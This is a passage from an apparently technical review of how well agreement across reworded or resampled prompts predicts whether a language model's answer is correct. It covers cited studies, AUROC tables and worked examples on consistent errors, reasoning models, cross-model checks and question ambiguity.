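Cox and colleagues also tried other ways to vary the answers. Adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message helped, though less than paraphrasing. Changing the temperature could also raise the AUROC, but accuracy then fell, which did not happen with changes to the prompt that kept its meaning.

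The comparison may overstate the benefit of rewording because the baseline repeats one randomly chosen paraphrase instead of the original question. A user who didn't reword would repeat the original, and if that is clearer than the average paraphrase, resampling could do better than it does in the table.

### Variation within and between wordings

To find out where the gain comes from, Cox and colleagues used their split of the variance among the answers' embeddings:

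1. For each wording, measure the variance of its answers around their own average, added up over all the dimensions of the embedding. The mean of these figures is the variation within wordings.
2. Measure the variance of the wordings' averages around the overall average. This is the variation between wordings.
3. Add the two to get the total variance, which serves as the uncertainty score.

For a one-dimensional example, let "Canberra" be 0 and "Sydney" be 1. One wording gives 0, 0, 0 and another gives 0, 1, 1. The variances within the two wordings are 0 and 2/9, which average 1/9. The wordings' averages are 0 and 2/3, and the variance of those averages is also 1/9. The two parts add up to 2/9, the variance of all six numbers, so half of the total variance comes from the difference between wordings.

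With twelve answers from GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the total variance had an AUROC of 83.5% when the answers came from one paraphrase and 87.4% when they came from four. With four paraphrases, the variation between paraphrases alone had an AUROC of 87.0%, but the variation among answers to the same paraphrase did almost as well, at 86.9%. Contradictions between paraphrases therefore can't be the only source of the gain. Averaging over several paraphrases also seems to help because the score no longer depends on a single one, which may make the model unusually sure or unsure. The two kinds of variation are not fully independent, since the embeddings are computed from the similarities among all twelve answers.

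### Base models and chat models

Rewording helped some models much more than others. Cox and colleagues compared Llama 2 Base (7 billion parameters), trained only to predict text, with Llama 2 Chat, the version Meta trained further on human feedback. They used twelve answers per question and total variance as the score.

| Model | Dataset | One paraphrase | Six paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
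| Base | TriviaQA | 87.5% | 88.1% |
| Chat | TriviaQA | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Base | Natural Questions | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Chat | Natural Questions | 68.1% | 73.1% |

The base model gained almost nothing, as the formula above predicts for a model whose answers hardly depend on wording. The chat model gained four to five points, which closed about half of its gap to the base model. Rewording therefore did not fully make up for whatever the further training had done to the signal.

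Cox and colleagues conclude that large pretrained models generalise well from particular wordings to the underlying question, and that post-training may then cause overfitting to wording. As further evidence, they report the prompt-sensitivity ratio, which is the variation between wordings divided by the total variation. Even a model that ignores wording has a ratio above zero, because the averages of small samples differ by chance. If each answer has variance σ², the average of s answers has variance σ²/s, so the baseline ratio for such a model is about 1/s. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, the baseline is 16.7%. On TriviaQA, the ratio was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model.

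These ratios are weaker evidence than they look. To avoid dividing by zero, Cox and colleagues add a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator. When all the answers to a question are identical, both variances are zero and the ratio comes out at 50%, even though the answers show no sensitivity to wording. If the published ratio is an average over questions, a model that is unanimous more often will appear more sensitive. Post-training tends to make a model's answers less varied, so this effect could produce the observed difference.

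Splitting the samples into six paraphrases with two answers each largely avoids the problem, because the baseline is also 50%. The ratios on TriviaQA were 52.8% and 53.5%, both close to the baseline and to each other. The AUROCs are better evidence for the effect of post-training. Lyu and colleagues, who resampled a single prompt, also found that tuning models to follow instructions made them harder to calibrate. Still, the comparison of base and chat models covers only one pair of small models from 2023, and post-training has changed a lot since.

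### Complete methods on newer models

Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on 500 questions from each dataset. Three of the datasets had free-text answers: TriviaQA; HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts; and CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage. Each model first gave one main answer, which every agreement method then scored using five responses. Of these methods, only SPUQ and Inv-Entropy reword the question.

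The table compares these two methods with three that resample the original prompt. SelfCheckGPT uses a classifier to estimate how strongly the resampled responses contradict each sentence of the main answer. Embedding similarity averages the cosine similarity across all pairs of responses. The bottom row is the overall average that Wang and Zhang report, and the other rows are simple averages calculated from the paper's detailed results.

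| AUROC averaged over | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Embedding similarity | SPUQ | Inv-Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.9% | 78.9% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 76.7% | 77.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.7% | 75.0% | 74.8% | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| TriviaQA | 76.8% | 78.2% | 76.6% | 80.3% | 79.9% |
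| HotpotQA | 78.2% | 80.3% | 77.3% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| CoQA | 73.3% | 76.3% | 75.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |
| Everything | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.5% | 77.6% | 75.6% |

SPUQ and Inv-Entropy had the two highest averages of all eleven agreement methods on GPT-5-mini and the two lowest on Qwen3-4B. They were also the best two on TriviaQA and the worst two on CoQA. On DeepSeek-V3.2, both did slightly worse than semantic entropy, so rewording doesn't simply work better on stronger models.

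Small differences in the table could be due to chance. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of the CoQA questions correctly, so its AUROCs there depend on only about 25 wrong answers.

Wang and Zhang's results look much less favourable to rewording than those of Cox and colleagues, but Cox and colleagues changed only the prompts, while Wang and Zhang compared complete methods that differ in both prompts and scores. SPUQ measures agreement with embeddings, and Wang and Zhang found that methods using embeddings generally did worse than those using a classifier for entailment and contradiction.

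The fairest comparison in their data is between SPUQ and embedding similarity, since both use the cosine similarity of embeddings. SPUQ was 3.8 points better on TriviaQA, fairly close to the gain Cox and colleagues found there. It was 2.2 points better on HotpotQA but 2.9 points worse on CoQA. CoQA questions often depend on earlier ones in the conversation, so rewriting them may easily change their meaning. The two methods aren't perfectly matched, because SPUQ compares each response with the main answer, while embedding similarity compares all pairs of responses.

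Inv-Entropy may have had too few responses to work well, since Song and colleagues designed it for repeated answers to ten versions of the question. Limiting it to five responses kept the amount of computation similar across methods, but the comparison doesn't show how well Inv-Entropy performs with more.

Two other comparisons from 2026 do not settle the question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), paraphrasing separated right answers from wrong ones better than resampling for GPT-4.1 nano, but slightly worse for GPT-4.1 mini. The paper's own method, which checks whether an answer stays the same across different contexts, did better than both in most cases. If that result holds elsewhere, varying the context around a question may predict correctness better than varying its wording.

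*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026) compared resampling a prompt with rewording it, using three calls for each method on 120 problems about quantities such as volumes and distances. Rewording used the original prompt and two versions written by hand, with all numbers and units unchanged. A third method wrote the same quantity in different forms, for example as a fraction or in another unit. Each method answered if at least two of its three results matched and otherwise abstained.

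This design is close to ideal, but the problems were too easy for the models. Paraphrasing had a risk-coverage area of zero in every test, so it released no wrong answers at any level of coverage. The results didn't support the paper's hypothesis that varying the form of the quantities would help, and there were too few errors to show which method was best. Future comparisons need harder questions, so that current models get a fair number wrong.

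### Adding the model's stated confidence

In Wang and Zhang's tests, Verbalized Probability Distribution (VPD) did nearly as well with one call as SPUQ did with five. VPD asks a model to list several possible answers and "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. Its average AUROC on the free-text datasets was 77.1%, against 77.6% for SPUQ. When Wang and Zhang repeated the VPD prompt five times and averaged the probabilities for answers with the same meaning, the AUROC rose to 82.5%.

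Methods that combine stated confidence with agreement reached about the same level. SteerConf, the best of them at 82.6%, asks the question with several prompts that urge the model to be more or less cautious, and collects an answer and a stated confidence from each. Its score is the product of three numbers:

- the average stated confidence, μ
- the stability of that confidence, 1/(1 + σ/μ), where σ is its standard deviation
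- the share of prompts that yield the most common answer

Suppose five such prompts give "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, with stated confidences of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the stability is 0.80. The share of matching answers is also 0.80, and the final score is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.45.

DiNCo, which averaged 81.7%, corrects for a model that gives high confidence to everything. It prompts the model for several candidate answers and a confidence in each. If the confidences in mutually exclusive answers add up to more than 1, it divides the confidence in the best answer by that sum. For example, if a model gives "Canberra" 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.8, the corrected confidence in "Canberra" is 0.9/1.7, or 0.53. DiNCo then averages this with the agreement among resampled answers. If four in five of those are "Canberra", the final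 score is 0.66.

SteerConf relies partly on prompt agreement, but its success is weak evidence for varying the prompt, because repeating the VPD prompt unchanged did just as well on average. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, repeated VPD had an AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 76.5% for SteerConf and 69.2% for semantic entropy. Combining signals does not always help. BSDetector, which combines resampling agreement with the model's own assessment of its answer, averaged 77.6%, slightly less than SelfCheckGPT.

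The comparison with stated confidence is less strict than the comparison among agreement methods. Asking for confidence changes the prompt, and repeating the question can change which answer the system returns, so the AUROCs are computed on slightly different sets of answers.

### Models that reason at length

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, so every extra call uses a lot of compute. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, 2026) tested three of these models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) on 17 tasks. They sampled repeatedly from the same prompt and compared agreement, measured as the share of samples that gave the majority answer, with the model's average stated confidence in that answer. They also averaged the two into a combined score.

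| Score and number of answers | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence, 1 | 71.3% | 73.8% | 68.5% |
| Stated confidence, 8 | 81.4% | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| Agreement, 2 | 70.6% | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| Agreement, 8 | 79.4% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Both, 2 | 84.2% | 80.2% | 74.9% |
| Both, 8 | 88.4% | 82.0% | 77.0% |

On average, combining agreement and stated confidence with two answers did better than either signal alone with eight. Part of the reason is probably that two answers can only match or differ, so agreement sorts the questions into only two groups, while stated confidence can rank the tied questions within each group. Del and colleagues also found that the two signals were least correlated when there were few answers, which is when combining them helped most. The exact weighting made little difference as long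 as both signals had some weight.

Agreement did better than stated confidence on some subjects, despite the averages. On law questions with eight answers, agreement had an AUROC of 66.8% and stated confidence had 59.4%. Combining the two signals with two answers reached only 65.4%. Agreement also did better on the AIME, a mathematics competition, although that test had just 60 problems. A developer therefore can't assume that stated confidence will be the better signal for a particular kind of question.

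Longer reasoning seems to weaken agreement as a signal. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at high and low reasoning effort, using the same number of tokens for each, and found that agreement was markedly less informative at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. Stated confidence remained a strong signal.

Althoubi (2026) offers an explanation in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which uses almost 75,000 answers from five benchmarks to compare the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. On questions with open-ended answers, the models also produced only 43% to 65% as many different answers as they did without reasoning.

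Some of this could arise because reasoning lets the model solve the easier questions, which leaves a different set of errors. Althoubi checked by looking only at the problems that each mode got wrong, and the effect remained in all nine possible comparisons. In the formula for two answers, reasoning raises b, the share of wrong answers that match. The AUROC then falls unless a, the share of right answers that match, rises by at least as much.

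Token probabilities are not a safe alternative. Portillo Wightman and colleagues used the log probability of the answer as a baseline, but Althoubi found that, with the same weights, a higher log probability could predict a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on.

Results for GPT-5.4 also suggest that resampling can fail on recent models. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 62% to 63% on three of six datasets and 48% to 50%, no better than chance, on the other three. Sampling up to 20 answers instead of 3 did not reliably help. On one of the datasets where semantic entropy failed, summaries of financial text, a variant that uses a different kind of entropy reached 72%, so the answers contained a usable signal that the standard score did not capture.

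These results for reasoning models come from repeated prompts, not reworded ones. Rewording could be most valuable for such models if their repeated errors depend on the exact text of the question, because a new wording might then lead to a different answer. If they make the same mistake with every wording, rewording would add work without detecting more errors. An experiment like that of Cox and colleagues, run on a current reasoning model with hard questions, could show which is the case.

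## When do all the prompts agree on a wrong answer?

All the prompts agree on a wrong answer when rewording doesn't affect the cause of the error, such as a falsehood the model learned in training. A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model repeats every time, either across resamples of one prompt or across paraphrases. A system that abstains only when its prompts disagree outputs every error that is consistent across them, so these errors set a lower limit on its selective risk. Rewording exposes some of the errors that resampling repeats, but far from all.

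### Where shared errors come from

The simplest cause of agreement on a wrong answer is a misconception common in the training text. If most sentences a model read about Australia's capital named Sydney, it would tend to answer "Sydney" to any faithful rewording of the question. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Too Consistent to Detect* that misconceptions in the training data and biases from later supervised training may cause consistent errors, but they did not test either explanation.

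Prompts can also agree on an answer that is out of date. A model asked who holds an office may name the previous holder because its training text ends before the change, and that answer can be very stable across prompts because the text supports it well. Huang (2026) points out in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* that several accounts generated by one model may all repeat the same memorised error.

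Some errors come from shortcuts, such as avoiding an option because of its position. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) shuffled the options of 48 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's for 35%. Rewording a question without reordering its options would not change this bias.

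A question can also contain a trap that a faithful paraphrase has to preserve. Many people who know that Noah built the ark still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate errors that a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge. A paraphrase can replace "took on the ark" with "brought aboard", but replacing "Moses" would change the question.

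Post-training can make any of these errors more uniform by concentrating the model's probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned versions. For the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of the wrong answers studied began with a token with a probability of at least 0.5. For the tuned version, about 20% began with a token with a probability of at least 0.9.

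Ding found a similar pattern in 50 samples per question. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer, compared with 82% for the mini model. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was still wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller test of three Claude models, Opus 4.7 was the most consistent but less accurate than Sonnet 4.6. Ding notes that post-training could explain these results, but comparing models of different sizes can't isolate its effect.

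### Errors that resampling repeats

Tan and colleagues measured how common consistent errors are under resampling. They used nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. The procedure was:

1. Get the model's answer at a temperature of zero, and keep the question if the answer is wrong.
2. Draw 15 more answers to the same prompt at a temperature of 0.5.
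3. Call the error consistent if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and inconsistent if even one differs.

Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew. Consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so.

The team then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models and both datasets. The self-check is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal states, and its figures are for training and testing on the same dataset.

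| Score | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Self-check | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Probe | 86–96% | 75–86% |

Semantic entropy's AUROC collapses partly because Tan and colleagues selected the consistent errors for showing no variation. Suppose all of these errors have zero entropy, and so does a share z of the right answers. The other right answers have higher entropy, so a right answer can tie with an error but never look more certain. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is z/2, which can't exceed 50%. If 90% of right answers have zero entropy, the AUROC is 45%, near the middle of the range in the table.

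The same selection makes semantic entropy look better on inconsistent errors, because the team chose those errors for showing some variation. The self-check and the probe provide better evidence that consistent errors are hard to detect, because the team used neither to sort the errors. The self-check's AUROC was 9 to 15 percentage points lower on consistent errors, and the probe's was 6 to 14 points lower.

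A consistent error in this sense doesn't require near certainty. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 90% and the right one 10%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 in effect squares these probabilities and rescales them, which raises the wrong answer to 98.8%. The chance that 15 samples all give it is then 0.988¹⁵, or about 83%. At a temperature of 1, it would be 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call consistent would therefore probably be less consistent at a higher temperature.

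Still, the trend with model size is a problem for any score based on resampling. The AUROC over all errors is the average of the AUROCs for consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by the number of errors in each group. If the AUROC is 88% for inconsistent errors and 45% for consistent ones, the overall AUROC is 79% when a fifth of all errors are consistent and 62% when three fifths are. A larger model can therefore make fewer errors in total while its agreement score gets worse at detecting the ones that remain.

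### Do the errors survive rewording?

Tan and colleagues repeated one prompt, so their results don't show how many of these errors a paraphrase would expose. *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed checking reworded questions, because a model can repeat the same mistake whenever it sees the same text. In the paper's example, a model kept answering "no" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" and gave false factors such as 7 and 13. It correctly answered "yes" when asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one.

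The part of SAC3 that uses rewording works as follows:

1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that it judges not to be equivalent.
2. The target model answers each one.
3. A language model compares each new question and answer, as a pair, with the original pair. This is necessary because "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?"
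4. The score is the share of pairs that don't match the original. A high score suggests an error.

The team compared this with ten resamples of the original question, using GPT-3.5 Turbo. All the numbers in the prime-number questions are prime. The senator questions ask whether a US senator from a given state ever attended a given college.

| Questions | AUROC, ten resamples | AUROC, ten rewordings |
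| --- | --- | --- |
| Prime numbers | 65.9% | 99.4% |
| Senators | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| HotpotQA | 74.2% | 81.3% |
| Natural Questions | 70.5% | 77.2% |

The results in the first two rows are less impressive than they look. The right answer is "yes" to every prime-number question and "no" to every senator question, and the researchers created the wrong answers by reversing the right ones. A model that answered "yes" to every reworded question about primes would get a perfect AUROC even if it couldn't tell whether a number was prime. The gain of about seven points on the other two datasets is a better guide, not far above the three to five points that Cox and colleagues found for GPT-3.5.

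The gain from rewording also varied between models. In a test on wrong answers only, the ten rewordings caught 97% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors on the senator questions, but 62% of GPT-4's and 66% of Google's PaLM 2's. Resampling caught 30%, 18% and 19%, respectively. On the prime number questions, rewording caught at least 90% of errors for all three models.

Kim, Gal and colleagues measured persistence more directly. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B got wrong. They asked each question in up to 30 paraphrases, combined with different instructions and temperature settings. With ten paraphrases, the model gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions. For 36% it never gave the right answer and never expressed doubt. For the other 2% it never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least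 once. Adding more paraphrases changed few of these classifications.

The 36% is an upper limit on the share of errors that are unanimous across all these conditions, because it also includes cases where the model was always wrong but gave different answers. Some of the never-right errors probably do vary in this way, since detectors designed to account for prompt sensitivity caught never-right errors almost as often as they caught errors that some wording corrected.

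A system that uses only a few paraphrases will miss some of the errors that a larger set would correct. On questions that a model answered correctly at least once across 30 paraphrases, the typical share of correct answers was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. If each paraphrase had an independent 17% chance of producing the right answer, five of them would all fail with probability 0.83⁵, or 39%. At 13%, the probability is 50%. The system could still detect a problem if the five wrong answers differed, but not if they all matched.

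Telling the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain had a much larger effect. When Kim, Gal and colleagues added this instruction, the share of errors where the model was never right and never expressed doubt fell from 36% to 4%. A question left this group if the model expressed doubt under even one condition, so the model may still have given confident wrong answers to most wordings. But even an occasional "I don't know" is useful to a system that looks for disagreement. The few errors that remained were harder to find, and seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average.

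Giving a model the option to abstain can also make it decline questions it would get right. *Not One Belief* (2026) examined 81 TriviaQA questions that Qwen2.5 7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking again in the same conversation, up to the tenth turn, corrected three of them, and asking in a new conversation corrected none. When offered the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of the questions it had got right both times.

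Ding's data suggest how often errors persist when the prompt template changes. The samples came from 53 members of a graduate computer science course, who each wrote their own prompts. Ding calls a question confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agree and at most 30% are right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, half of the questions were confidently wrong for at least one participant, and 28% were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them. On average, only 2.5 people ran each question with a given model, so more prompts might have exposed more errors. Some GPQA questions also seem to have a faulty answer key, so a few of the answers counted as errors may be right.

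Simhi and colleagues studied confident errors that do depend on the prompt. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly in a plain format, both at temperature zero and in five random samples. Then they put each question in a new setting, such as a message from a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers in these settings had certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This held whether they measured certainty by token probability or semantic entropy.

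They also compared the child's message with a story about two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. With semantic entropy as the measure, 7% to 27% of the questions that produced confident errors in at least one setting did so in both, compared with 3% to 11% expected by chance. If each setting produced the same number of confident errors, 13% to 43% of the errors in one also occurred in the other. These errors are therefore not random, but most depend on the setting.

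Resampling the child's message would often repeat such an error, but asking the plain question would expose it. The researchers chose questions that the model could answer in that form. Paraphrasing the question but keeping the child's message around it might not help, so a system could vary the template as well as the question's wording, and include at least one plain version.

### Asking a different model

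A second model may correctly answer a question that the first gets wrong under every wording. Tan and colleagues took the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made consistent errors under resampling and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

Several methods use this difference. Tan and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Xue and others that draws several answers from both the target model and a second model and measures how well the answers agree. Tan and colleagues say this requires 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

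Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) combine disagreement between models and disagreement among one model's repeated answers into one score. According to MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the combined score identified unreliable answers better than either part alone on ten tasks, including question answering and mathematics. It often needed fewer queries than measuring a single model's consistency. Choosing comparison models from different companies worked better than the more complicated methods the team tried. Disagreement between models was most useful for questions with one right answer and could do worse on open-ended tasks.

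Tan and colleagues pass the first model's answer through a second model and train a probe on the second model's internal states. They then combine this probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. For consistent errors, the combination raised the AUROC from 75–86% to 81–93%. The method needs no additional answers, but it needs access to both models' internal states.

The second model's size mattered more than its family. For Qwen2.5 7B's consistent errors on SciQ, the original probe had an AUROC of 82.5%. Adding a probe on a second model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 83.6% for a Qwen model and 84.5% for a Llama model. With models of about 70 billion parameters, the figures were 86.9% and 87.9%. The best combination with the large Qwen model did not use the original probe. Part of the benefit of a second model may therefore come from its being a better model, which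 would also help explain the low overlap of 9.6%.

Other studies found that different models often make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard. The table shows these results alongside those from Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models on GPQA. In Ding's rows, the chance level accounts for each model's preference for certain answer letters.

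| Models compared | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Chance level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs on HELM | 60% | 33% |
| All pairs on Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 50% | 27% |

Ding's figures come from only 12 to 15 questions per pair, and the result for Opus was not statistically significant. Kim, Garg and colleagues had far more data, and found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, their regression predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it predicts 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about two percentage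 points.

These percentages are compatible with the 9.6% from Tan and colleagues, which has a different denominator. Suppose Qwen makes consistent errors on 100 questions and Llama answers 70 of them correctly. If Llama gives the same wrong answer as Qwen to 60% of the other 30, the two models share 18 errors. If Llama repeats half of those in every sample, nine are consistent for both. The 60% is a share of the 30 questions that both models get wrong, and the 9% is a share of all 100 of Qwen's consistent errors. A system that abstains when the models disagree would give the 18 shared wrong answers and abstain on the other 82 questions. Models can also be wrong in more ways in free-text answers than in multiple choice, which should make exact matches rarer.

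Adding more models doesn't reliably produce the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so all 15 agreed on a wrong answer for at most 1.6%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all got 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, though they did not always choose the same wrong option. Requiring every model to agree would exclude nearly all errors, but it would also reject every right answer where even one weak model chose a different option.

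### Training a model to answer paraphrases alike

Developers could train a model to give the same answer however a user words the question. This training would probably make agreement across prompts a weaker signal of correctness. That is an inference from how the training would work, not a measured result.

Suppose a model gives answer k probabilities of pₖ and qₖ under two wordings of the same question, and training penalises the difference, Σ (pₖ − qₖ)². The penalty is zero whenever both wordings yield the same answer with certainty, whether that answer is "Canberra" or "Sydney". Since the penalty doesn't depend on which answer is right, it rewards agreement whether or not accuracy improves.

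For example, suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions, each worded five ways, and training then makes it give all five wordings of a question the answer that was already most common among them.

| Right answers out of five | Questions before | Questions after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 |

The training raises the average accuracy of a single wording from 78% to 80%, but it also raises the selective risk of a system that answers only when all five wordings agree. Before training, the system answers 70 of the 100 questions and gets 10 wrong, a risk of 14%. Afterwards it answers all 100 and gets 20 wrong, a risk of 20%. The AUROC of unanimity as a confidence score falls from 62.5% to 50%, because the five wordings now agree on every question, whether the answer is right or wrong.

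Training could instead spread the right answer from the wordings that already produce it to those that don't, and this would be more likely if the developer also trained on known right answers. Kim, Gal and colleagues' results suggest that without those known answers, many errors could become more uniform. When a model got the original question wrong but some paraphrase right, the right answer typically appeared for only 13% to 17% of paraphrases. Training the model to give its most common answer for every wording would usually remove the right one, unless the wrong answers varied widely.

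Ordinary post-training can affect agreement across resampled answers differently from agreement across reworded prompts. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, it made models more confident in their errors under a single prompt, but Cox and colleagues' comparison of a base model with a chat model suggests that it can also make models more sensitive to wording. Consistency training would reduce that sensitivity, so rewording would expose fewer additional errors. A developer who trains a model this way should therefore measure again how often its unanimous answers are right, using questions left out of the training.

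## When do prompts disagree for reasons other than ignorance?

A system that abstains when answers disagree will sometimes withhold a good answer, because answers can disagree even when the model has all the information it needs. A paraphrase may have changed the question, the question may have several readings, the prompt's layout may have affected the answer, or the comparison software may have treated equivalent answers as different.

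### When a paraphrase changes the question

"What is the highest mountain on Earth?" and "What is the tallest mountain on Earth?" have different answers, although they look like the same question. Everest is the highest, measured from sea level, and Mauna Kea in Hawaii is the tallest, measured from its base on the ocean floor. A model that answers "Everest" to the first and "Mauna Kea" to the second is right both times, yet it gets a lower agreement score than a model that answers "Everest" twice.

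Even rare changes of meaning can cause many needless abstentions. Suppose each of five paraphrases has an independent 10% chance of changing the right answer, and the model correctly answers whatever question it gets. A system that requires all five answers to match would abstain on 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, of questions, although the model could have answered every one correctly. If the system allows one answer to differ, it abstains on only about 8%, but it also releases wrong answers that a single good paraphrase would have exposed.

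A developer can discard paraphrases that change the question's meaning, or leave the question alone and vary only the instructions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues took the second approach in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) to avoid introducing ambiguity. They used ten variants with phrases such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and note that larger changes are hard to make without altering the meaning of some questions. But the safest variants change the least, so they are less likely to expose an error that depends on how the question is worded.

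### When the question has several readings

"Who won the World Cup in 2015?" has at least three right answers: the United States in women's football, New Zealand in men's rugby and Australia in men's cricket. Each paraphrase of the question may nudge the model towards a different sport, so three faithful paraphrases can produce three different answers that are all correct.

Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about what a question means, which they call denotational, from uncertainty about the answer, which they call epistemic. They write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over possible readings d:

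P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q).

Suppose a model assigns each sport a probability of one third and can correctly name the winner of each tournament. It will name each of the three countries a third of the time. A model that assigns rugby a probability of one but guesses evenly among the same three countries will produce the same distribution of answers, so a score based only on the answers can't distinguish the two models.

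Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM model on AmbigQA, whose questions come from real Google searches and which human annotators judged to have several readings. They prompted the model to write out one reading before answering. They drew ten answers to each question and used the share that matched the temperature-zero answer as the confidence score. They counted an answer as right if it was right for any reading.

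| Questions | AUROC, answer probability | AUROC, agreement | Coverage at 80% accuracy, agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unambiguous | 84.3% | 83.0% | 45% |
| Ambiguous | 73.1% | 82.1% | 26% |

Ranking answers by agreement worked almost as well on ambiguous questions as on clear ones, while ranking them by probability did much worse. But if 80% of the answers given had to be right, the system could answer far fewer of the ambiguous questions. Lower accuracy explains part of that gap, since PaLM was right on 45% of the ambiguous questions and 52% of the clear ones. These results come from sampling answers to one prompt repeatedly, and paraphrases that favour different readings could further reduce how many questions the system can answer.

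None of the scores identified ambiguous questions well. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. Cole and colleagues suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, the answer to "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the date. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that later models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask a clarifying question.

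### Clarifying before comparing

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge by replacing paraphrases with clarifications:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "The World Cup here means the Rugby World Cup."
2. The system adds each clarification to the question and draws several answers.
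3. It splits the entropy of all the answers into a part between clarifications and a part within them.

Paraphrases are supposed to share one right answer, so disagreement between them is a fault in the model or the paraphrases. The same formula applies to clarifications, but its disagreement term is now a sign of ambiguity, because clarifications can have different right answers. The uncertainty within clarifications then measures the model's lack of knowledge, provided that ambiguity is the only other source of uncertainty.

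In the World Cup example, both models have a total entropy of 1.58 bits. For the model that knows all three winners, all of that entropy comes from differences between clarifications, so the system could list the three answers or ask which sport the user means. If the other model still guesses evenly after each clarification, all of its entropy remains within each clarification, and the system should abstain.

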